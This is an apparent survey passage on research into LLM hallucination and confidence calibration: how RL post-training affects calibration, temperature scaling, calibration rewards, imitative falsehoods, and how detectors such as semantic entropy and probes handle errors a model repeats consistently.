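Web search wouldn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever a search fails. The proposal targets mainstream benchmarks because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. AA-Omniscience already deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which is the proposed penalty for t = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not test how much models would change if the scoring changed.

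### Newer results from reinforcement learning

Today's reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward depends on whether a program finds the final answer correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

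During training, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the model got more answers right. But AUROC, measured from token probabilities, fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so the scores had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

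The damage may be greater on tasks unlike those in training. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured its stated confidence. On mathematics benchmarks, RLVR improved AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66 and lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. On six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science and other kinds of reasoning, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55 and ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.48. The model also got fewer of those questions right, but stated its confidence as if the improvement in mathematics had carried over.

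### What a detector loses

If post-training only stretches the scores, a detector can still rank answers as well as before. A simple model of sharpening raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one. With an exponent of 5, a 60/40 split becomes:

0.6⁵ ÷ (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.88

The split is now 88/12. A detector with access to these probabilities loses no information, because raising them to the power 1/5 and rescaling restores the 60/40 split. If every question has two candidate answers and the exponent is always the same, the questions also keep the same uncertainty ranking, so AUROC doesn't change.

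Overconfidence is harder to correct when a detector only has access to samples. If the model's probability is split 60/40 between two answers, the chance that all ten samples give the leading answer is 0.6%. With an 88/12 split, it is 29%. Ten identical answers give an estimated probability of 100%, and rescaling can't recover the original 60% because an easy question with ten identical answers gets the same score.

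The loss also appears in AUROC. Suppose a second question's answers are split 90/10 before sharpening and more than 99.99% to one side afterwards. The exact probabilities rank the 60/40 question as more uncertain both before and after sharpening. A detector that uses agreement among ten samples, counting ties as half, ranks the two questions correctly 94% of the time before sharpening but only 85% afterwards, because both questions now often produce ten identical answers.

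Sharpening can therefore make a confabulation look like a consistent error. If the leading answer at 60/40 is wrong, the model gives that same wrong answer under greedy decoding before and after post-training, but ten samples are about 48 times as likely to all give it afterward.

In this example, sampling at a temperature of 5 would restore the original split for one-token answers. Real post-training doesn't apply one exponent to every question, and very high temperatures make longer answers incoherent. Drawing more samples is safer, but it takes more computation to recover variation that the base model would have shown in a few samples.

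Experiments on real models suggest that token probabilities often keep more information than stated confidence does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The average probability of its answer tokens partly separated them, with an AUROC of 0.72, but was almost as badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36 against 0.37 for stated confidence.

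The same measure did badly in mathematics, with an AUROC of only 0.52. Damani and colleagues point out that a reasoning model usually reaches its answer before it writes the final line. The answer tokens in that line are nearly certain because they repeat what the model has already written. Sampling whole chains of reasoning avoids this problem, but sharpening can still affect it.

### Rescaling with temperature

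The standard way to correct the scale is temperature scaling. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, give the formula. The model computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each of its K options. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, τ, before turning them into probabilities:

p(option i) = exp(z_i ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ τ)

An operator chooses the τ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of graded questions. Applying τ is the same operation as changing the sampling temperature, but here it changes only the reported confidence, not the answers.

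Suppose a model has only two options and reports 95% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time. A τ of about 2.1 turns 95% into 80% and 99% into 90%. With two options, changing τ never changes how answers rank by confidence, so it can correct ECE but cannot raise AUROC.

A single temperature also tends to work only on the kind of question used to choose it. If the same model's 95% answers are right only 60% of the time in another subject, correcting their confidence requires a τ of about 7.3. The first value would lower it only to 80%. Jin and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback for general-purpose models, which answer questions on every subject. They instead fine-tune the model with an objective that discourages overly concentrated probabilities, and they report the clearest advantage on unfamiliar subjects.

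### Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues tried to repair Qwen3-4B by adding a round of SFT after its reinforcement learning. For comparison, they gave other copies of the model further training with GRPO or DPO on the same data. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options in classification tasks. In open-ended tasks, they used a version of P(True). These are the averages over seven tasks:

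| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After more GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

SFT improved the ranking as well as the calibration, and rescaling alone wouldn't have improved the ranking. But the model trained on examples of the same seven tasks it was tested on, including examples of judging its own answers. It may have learned which questions in those datasets it tends to get wrong, as an accuracy probe does, and probes often do much worse on new datasets. The extra data can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO and DPO used it too and either barely changed AUROC or lowered it.

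SFT can also damage a model's abilities. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on the solutions that come with GSM8K, its accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they trained it on correct solutions the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

The benefit was clearest in a system that searched for documents only when confidence was below a threshold. On TriviaQA, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the released model's searches only from 25% to 31% of questions. Its confidence was at least 0.9 on the other 69%, but it could answer only 54% of all questions correctly without searching. It therefore gave wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.9 on at least 15% of all questions. After SFT, the same change in threshold increased searches from 2% to 84% of questions. Searching on 58% of questions achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

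### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to change the reward so that overconfidence lowers it. Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier score from the usual reward. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

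If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, and that maximum is p². If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% therefore earns 0.36 on average, while claiming 100% earns only 0.2. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Other scoring rules may not preserve that second incentive. Suppose the penalty were the logarithmic loss, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right that stated 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average. It could do better by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating zero confidence, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier version rules this out.

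They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, sometimes removing the paragraphs needed to answer, and then tested it on that dataset and six others:

| Test and training method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, ordinary RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

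Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip that reasoning.

An ECE of 0.21 on new datasets is still poor. On such datasets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 100%, though RLCR's totals were closer to 100% than ordinary RLVR's.

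Lee and Lee confirm the pattern with Qwen3-8B. On benchmarks outside mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.48 for ordinary RLVR. Their method, RL-ARC, reached 0.17 by having the model state separate confidences in its reasoning and its answer, and penalising both when the answer is wrong. RL-ARC's AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for RLCR. A separate confidence estimator, trained on the RLVR model's graded answers, ranked mathematics answers as well as RL-ARC did, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its AUROC fell to 0.57 on the other benchmarks.

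It is less clear whether training a model to state accurate confidence makes its answers less accurate. Ma and colleagues argue that for an overconfident model, the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. When both models had to state a confidence with their answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the averages over all five benchmarks were closer, at 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% for GRPO. GRPO averaged 60.4% when the model didn't have to state a confidence.

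One remedy is to apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state confidence. This gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, so much of the trade-off between accuracy and calibration may come from the way RLCR combines the two rewards.

### Errors that the model holds without doubt

All these repairs improve the average match between confidence and accuracy, and some improve the ranking. They help much less with wrong answers that the model treats like its right ones.

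Temperature scaling gives equal scores to answers that had equal scores before. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, perfect recalibration would give all 750 unanimous answers a confidence of 93.3%, including the 50 wrong ones, so the error floor would stay at 6.7%.

SFT and RLCR can do more because they use graded answers. If a model is often wrong about prime numbers, training can teach it to lower its confidence whenever it gets a question like the one about 3691. This works only if something in the question or the model's internal state distinguishes the errors from correct answers. Otherwise, an RLCR model would earn the most reward by stating the average accuracy of the whole group as its confidence, which for those 750 questions means 93% every time, including for the 50 wrong answers. Xie and colleagues likewise warn that their scores may be unreliable in areas where a model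 is systematically biased.

Going back to the base model might not help either. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated only on questions that resemble their training data, where the answers that appear in the text count as correct. They name TruthfulQA as a likely exception because it tests common human misconceptions. A model that has learned to predict what people write can give a popular falsehood a high probability even before post-training.

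## Why a model gives the same wrong answer every time

When a model simply doesn't know a fact, its answers tend to vary, as they did for Adam Kalai's birthday. It repeats an error only if something makes one wrong answer more likely than any other answer, including the right one. The cause can be a popular falsehood in the training text, a misleading association, the wording of the prompt or an earlier mistake in the same response. The evidence is strongest for misleading associations, because researchers have deliberately added them to training data and seen confident errors appear.

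### Falsehoods that people repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly likely under the model's training text. The paper contrasts this with a multiplication mistake by GPT-3, which gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because training rewards it for reproducing them.

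Suppose 80% of the passages on some topic state a myth and 20% correct it. A calibrated base model would repeat the myth about 80% of the time. Post-training could strengthen that preference until nearly every sample contained the myth, although it can also teach a model to correct the myth. Lin and colleagues thought that training on goals other than imitation was more promising than simply making models larger.

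TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. The largest GPT-3 model's answers included the claims that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis and that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model output "You smash a mirror", while the largest produced an answer about seven years of bad luck.

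The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could explain part of this. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which produced 437 of the 817 questions. The model may have answered some of these wrongly because of odd phrasing rather than a misconception. But larger models did better than smaller ones on control questions with the same syntax but no misconceptions, so phrasing is unlikely to be the main reason.

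The main TruthfulQA results use one greedy answer per question, so they don't show whether a model would repeat its errors. *The Confidence Manifold* reports low semantic entropy for wrong answers on this benchmark, which suggests that many of them recur.

Newer scores are hard to compare with those from 2021. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.67 on TruthfulQA for DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, but uses a different scoring method. The wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are true, a problem that *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove from truthfulness benchmarks. A true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon", so a program could score well just by detecting negation. The paper therefore calls for false answers that contain negations too.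 The same shortcut could have inflated the high AUROCs that *The Confidence Manifold* reported for probes on TruthfulQA.

### Associations that stand in for facts

Training text can cause repeated errors even if every statement in it is true. Suppose 90% of the people with a certain surname were born in the same city. If a model has no other information about someone with that name, the city is a sensible guess, and 90% confidence in it is well calibrated. The model will still be wrong about one person in ten, with the same confidence as for the other nine.

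Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created this situation deliberately. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. A setting called ρ controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute. At ρ = 0 all attributes were random, and at ρ = 0.9 the surname determined an attribute 90% of the time. They trained small models on half of the people and kept the other half for testing.

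As ρ rose, detectors based on token probabilities and a probe of the models' internal states became much worse at identifying wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. With a higher ρ, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people in their training data. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million. Because the training data contained no false statements and only ρ changed, the experiment is good evidence that the association caused the errors.

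The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and collected ten answers to each. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's usual answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles:

overlap = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either

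Agreement among the ten answers and the models' stated confidence both rose with this overlap. However, Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training data. Things that share many articles are also more likely to be related, so some of the rise could come from correct answers.

Removing such associations from a model would make it much worse at generalising. For a simplified kind of model, Wang and colleagues prove that any version that generalises well must pick up the correlations in its data. A version that only memorised its examples would have no basis for a confident guess about anyone new, which would make it easy to check but nearly useless on new cases.

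An association can even outweigh what the prompt says. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

In the same researchers' test on pairs of similar scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they could answer separate questions about the facts that ruled that person out. Hu and colleagues suggest that training text links short distances with walking far more often than it links car washes with driving, and that models follow the more frequent link. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because their experiments record only the models' answers, not the process that produced them.

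### Errors on questions the model can answer

The scientist questions show that a model can have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. To study such errors, researchers must first establish what a model knows. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the answer as known if all six matched the reference and as unknown if none did. Llama-3.1-8B got all six right on 66% of questions from TriviaQA, none right on 31%, and one to five right on the remaining 3%.

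They then asked the known questions again with different opening instructions. In some prompts they told the model to be accurate, in some they imitated a hesitant user, and in others they made ordinary requests for help. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered Arctic fox. With the new prompts, the three models tested got 4% to 6% of the known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The knowledge test included three worked examples and the new prompts only one, which may account for some of the changes.

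Getting a question wrong six times doesn't prove that a model lacks the answer, so Simhi and colleagues checked their categories by steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it answers. They averaged the internal states behind right answers and behind wrong ones, then pushed the model from the wrong average towards the right one:

new state = old state + α × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

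Here α is the steering strength. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors on known questions and less than 8% of those on unknown ones.

This supports the distinction between the two groups, but it doesn't show that any individual error is labeled correctly. Steering failed to correct most errors in both groups, and it corrected a few errors on questions whose answers the model supposedly didn't know. Simhi and colleagues calculated a separate steering direction for each group, so part of the difference may come from one direction being better than the other.

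Many errors on known questions came with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. For the base version of Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the figure was 40% by token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. Mistral answered about 9% of its known questions wrongly under ordinary prompts, so it made high-certainty errors on roughly 2% to 4% of its known questions.

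Answers that are "certain" in this sense can still vary. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier paper by Simhi and colleagues, reports a threshold of only 0.5 for the base version of Mistral, which is low enough for repeated sampling to reveal disagreement. About 20% of that model's errors were above 0.5, whereas about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors were above 0.9. The instruction-tuned model's errors are therefore much more likely to escape a sampling detector.

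A model's confident errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between a model's confident errors under two different prompts, dividing the number of errors in both sets by the number in either. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. Something about particular questions therefore makes confident errors more likely. But most confident errors under one prompt were not confident errors under the other, so the wording of the prompt matters too.

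Popular falsehoods cannot explain most of the errors on questions that models can answer. If they did, different models should make the same mistakes, but *HACK* found an overlap of only 9% to 16% between two models' errors on questions that both could answer.

A probe trained to detect these errors under one type of prompt worked almost as well under the others, which suggests that the errors share some internal cause, though the experiments don't identify it. In *HACK*, systems that abstained when the model was uncertain handled errors well overall but did much worse on the confident ones, while a probe's performance dropped only slightly. Including more of these errors in the probe's training data improved its results on them further. It is well established that models make confident errors on questions they can answer, but nobody has yet shown why a harmless change of prompt triggers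 them.

### One false claim after another

An error can also become fixed partway through a response, because a model chooses each token based on everything before it, including its own mistakes. The repeated answer about 3691 may be an example. Once a response begins with "No", the model is likely to continue by naming divisors, even though 3691 is prime and has none besides 1 and itself.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this process in long factual responses, mostly from Qwen3 models. Claude, using web search, judged whether each claim in a response had support. A larger model, such as Qwen3-14B, served as a reference for how likely each next token should have been. For every possible next token, Chakrabarti calculated the disagreement between the two models:

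δ = ln(probability from the model) − ln(probability from the stronger model)

The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the bias, and the variance of δ is the risk. They add up to the overall squared disagreement:

average of δ² = bias² + risk

Suppose a smaller model gives one token 90% and another 10%, while the stronger model gives them 99% and 1%. The values of δ are −0.10 and 2.30. Their weighted average is 0.14, so the squared bias is 0.02, but the risk is 0.52. The models agree closely on average, but one time in ten the smaller model will pick a token to which the stronger model gives a probability of only 1%.

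Risk in this sense cannot be calculated from the smaller model alone. In the example, the smaller model's entropy is 0.33. If the stronger model had also given the tokens 90% and 10%, that entropy would still be 0.33, but the risk would be zero.

Entropy, bias and risk all rose sharply at the first unsupported claim in a response. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the spike in entropy, which measures the model's own uncertainty, halved within one token, while the spike in risk took three to five tokens to halve. But the difference lasted only a few tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, entropy and the square root of risk both settled about 10% above their earlier levels, so these measurements don't show that risk stays high long after uncertainty has faded.

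False claims tended to follow one another. In Qwen3-8B responses that contained both true and false claims, the next claim was false 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. Some of this difference could arise because responses group the obscure parts of a topic together, which puts hard claims next to each other.

To test for cause and effect, Chakrabarti changed the model's next-token probabilities at selected points to lower risk while keeping bias the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response dropped by 35% to 74% across six models. Raising the risk did not produce a similar drop in the Qwen and OLMo models, so disturbing the response does not by itself explain the improvement. Chakrabarti describes the figures as a ceiling on what a practical method could achieve, because they use the best of several settings for each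 model, picked after the results were in, and because the method needs the stronger model to run alongside.

A narrower version of the experiment reduced risk only between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is weaker evidence because the test used only cases in which the second claim was originally false. After a false claim, Qwen3-8B's next claim is true about half the time anyway, so generating the second claim again without reducing risk might have worked as well.

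The paper's title refers to how errors build up in larger models, which still make fewer errors overall. On one set of prompts, the error rate of Qwen3-32B rose from about 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end, while that of the smallest Qwen3 model rose from about 63% to 72%.

### Semantic entropy on follow-on claims

Chakrabarti also tested whether semantic entropy would detect the later false claims. For each claim, an entailment model compared it with 25 other responses to the same prompt and judged whether each response supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy of that three-way split. These are the average scores for false claims:

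| Model | First false claim | False claims that followed directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

There were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first claims, so a detector that is weaker on follow-on claims is weaker on most of the errors. But the averages don't show how many errors it would miss, because there are no matching scores for true claims. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to later work.

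A low score in this test may also mean something different from a low score on a short question. Suppose a model invents a minor prize in a scientist's biography, and none of the other 25 responses mentions it. All 25 neither support nor contradict the claim, so its entropy is zero, even though the model invented the prize only once. Some of the follow-on claims may score low because they are obscure details like this, not because the model would repeat them.

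Commitment within a response therefore explains a consistent error only if the model makes the same first mistake each time, as it did with 3691. If the first mistake varies between samples, the claims built on it will usually vary too. Commitment is a plausible cause of some consistent errors, but Chakrabarti's experiments don't measure how many.

The measurements of bias and risk also depend on the stronger model. If both models have learned the same popular falsehood, their disagreement will be small exactly where the error is most stable. Replacing the larger Qwen3 model with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from a different developer, gave the same general pattern, so the results don't depend on one particular reference model, though they still depend on having a better-informed one.

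### A stable preference for one wrong answer

A popular falsehood, an association or a badly chosen prompt can make one wrong answer the model's most likely reply to a question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agreement among wrong answers this preference for one answer can explain. If it explains only part, answers sampled together must agree more often than the model's usual probabilities predict.

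GPT-4.1 was given hard multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set and produced batches of 50 answers to the same question. The most common answer was wrong in about half of the batches. The published figures imply that, on average, 87% of the answers in those batches were the same wrong option.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take each batch of samples whose most common answer is wrong, and record the share of samples that gave it.
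2. Use other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its wrong answers among the alternatives.
3. Simulate batches of independent answers with those frequencies, and keep the ones whose most common answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated batches by the average agreement in the real ones.

A result of 1 means a fixed preference explains all the agreement. If the real batches averaged 80% agreement and the simulated ones 60%, the result would be 0.75.

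For three models in the GPT-4.1 family, a fixed preference explained 0.81 to 0.93 of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME, where the answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice options, it explained 0.59 to 0.78. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the estimates were between 1.00 and 1.06 on both tests. Zhang and colleagues confirmed by simulation that values slightly above 1 come from estimating each preference from only a few batches.

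The gap between GPT-4.1 and the open models may come entirely from how the data were collected. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the temperature. Zhang and colleagues collected the open models' answers themselves, using one procedure and a temperature of 0.7. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the procedure.

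Different prompts alone could produce such a gap. If half of the prompts always led a model to one wrong answer and the other half always led it to another, every batch of 50 would agree completely, but the combined data would show a 50/50 preference. Simulated batches with that preference would average only about 56% agreement, so the result would be 0.56 even though each prompt always produces the same error. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing the preference to vary between batches more than accounted for the unexplained agreement on AIME.

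The result for the open models is not very surprising, because repeated samples from a model with the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution. A fixed preference should therefore explain nearly all of their agreement. The finding mainly confirms that no additional effect makes the samples agree.

Calling a repeated error a stable preference doesn't explain where it came from, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to identify its origin. That would require linking the error to particular training data. Wang and colleagues could do this for their small models because they had written the data themselves. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so any account of why one of these models repeats a specific error is still mostly conjecture, although popular falsehoods and misleading associations are well-supported explanations of repeated errors in general.

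## How well detectors find consistent errors

A common falsehood or a misleading association can make one wrong answer so likely that every sample contains it. Tan and colleagues measured how much this weakens different detectors by testing each one separately on consistent errors and on errors that vary between samples. Their paper is the most direct evidence on this question, though it covers only short factual answers from open models.

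### Two matched sets of errors

The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, graded each greedy answer against the reference answer. A wrong answer counted as a consistent error if all 15 samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, matched it under the entailment test used in semantic entropy. Otherwise, it counted as an inconsistent error.

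They first counted both types of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 and 50, the consistent share rises from one in seven to one in three. The counts don't show whether the consistent errors occur on the same questions as model size increases. A larger model might learn the answers to some questions but start giving the same wrong answer each time to others.

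To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each dataset. One set contained only consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers, so a trained probe couldn't do better on one type just because it had more examples. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two datasets, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

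| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

Semantic entropy goes from the best of the three untrained detectors to the worst. The test's design almost guarantees this. The detector draws ten samples at the same temperature of 0.5, so an error that all 15 earlier samples repeated will nearly always appear in all ten. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary across samples. At a higher temperature, some of these errors would probably have varied too, and semantic entropy might have caught a few.

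The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a consistent error doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Token probability did little better than guessing, so the models gave their repeated wrong answers nearly as much probability as their right ones. P(True) did better than chance in all eight tests but was never very good.

Probes did best, but an AUROC of 0.81 still means that they ranked about one in five pairs of correct and wrong answers in the wrong order. Tan and colleagues trained them on sets in which every wrong answer was a consistent error, so the probes learned from the same type of error they would face. A probe in ordinary use would lack this advantage, and the results in *HACK* suggest that one trained on a normal mixture of errors might do worse.

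### Adding a second model's internal states

Consistent errors tend to differ between models. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this in what they call a cross-model probe:

1. The original model answers the question, and a probe of its hidden state estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong.
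2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer without writing anything.
3. A separate probe makes its own estimate from the verifier's hidden state.
4. The detector combines the two estimates, with a weight w between 0 and 1 that works best on a validation set:

score = (1 − w) × original model's probe + w × verifier's probe

On consistent errors, the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other dataset. It helped in all 16 comparisons. The verifier adds little computation because it only has to process one answer.

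Most of the benefit of a large verifier seems to come from its greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. With the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the AUROC was 0.869, and the best weight was 1, which means ignoring the original model's hidden state. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination with the original probe. Two verifiers with only 3 billion parameters did slightly worse than the original probe when used alone, but combining each with that probe raised the AUROC to between 0.836 and 0.845. A small model can evidently supply some information that the original model's hidden state lacks, although the improvement is modest.

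### Clustering and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that results like these follow from what uncertainty methods measure. In their view, mainstream methods are a form of unsupervised clustering. These methods group a model's outputs and measure how concentrated the groups are, without using any information about which group is true.

Semantic entropy clusters answers openly. Other methods do so less visibly, by building a graph in which the link between two answers is stronger the more similar their meanings are. One such method computes the eigenvalues λ of a matrix that describes the graph, called its normalized Laplacian, and adds them up as follows:

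uncertainty = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

The formula in effect counts the distinct meanings among the answers. Ten answers that split into two groups with unrelated meanings score 2, and ten answers that all mean the same thing score 1, whether they are true or false.

This part of the argument is correct for any score based on agreement. Agreement still gives some information about truth, since semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases, in which the model is visibly unsure, dominate such averages. They propose measuring how many errors a detector catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the agreement detector flagged 100 of 800 right answers, or 12.5%, so it would fail this test even though it removed three-quarters of the errors.

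The argument is weaker for P(True). Chen and colleagues plot the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B and show that answers with high and low P(True) lie in separate regions, which they take as evidence of implicit clustering. But the model computes P(True) from its hidden states, so answers with high and low scores would probably lie in different regions even if the score tracked truth perfectly. Tan and colleagues also found that P(True) can still partly separate consistent errors from correct answers.

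Chen and colleagues say their argument does not apply to token-level measures, ensembles of separately trained models, or classifiers trained on correctness labels. They recommend these classifiers because the labels connect the score to something outside the model. The probes that Tan and colleagues tested are classifiers of this kind, and the results suggest that the hidden state often contains some trace of the error even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

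That trace may not be knowledge that the answer is false, because probes can rely on shortcuts. The probes transferred between SciQ and TriviaQA still averaged 0.75, so they probably did not rely on a shortcut specific to one dataset. They could still have used a general cue that works on both, such as an obscure subject.

Different methods also disagree about which answers are uncertain. On QASC, another set of science questions, Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of cases that each of three methods rated most uncertain. For any two methods, only 8% to 22% of the cases on either list were on both. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign that the scores are unreliable, but the methods could also be responding to different kinds of error.

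### When agreement and token probability differ

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by two measurements, agreement between samples and the probability of the answer's tokens. The taxonomy takes its name from the initials of the four combinations. In the table, each cell gives the name of the error and the scores that should detect it:

| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift: agreement | Entrenched: neither |
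| **Low token probability** | Confabulation: both | Knotted: token probability |

"Confabulation" is narrower here than in Farquhar and colleagues' work, where it would also cover drift. A consistent error can be entrenched or knotted. When it is knotted, the model repeats one answer but gives its tokens a low probability, perhaps because it can word that answer in many ways. This may be why token probability did slightly better than chance on consistent errors in six of Tan and colleagues' eight tests. According to Chauhan, only a separate judge model trained independently of the first model can detect an entrenched error.

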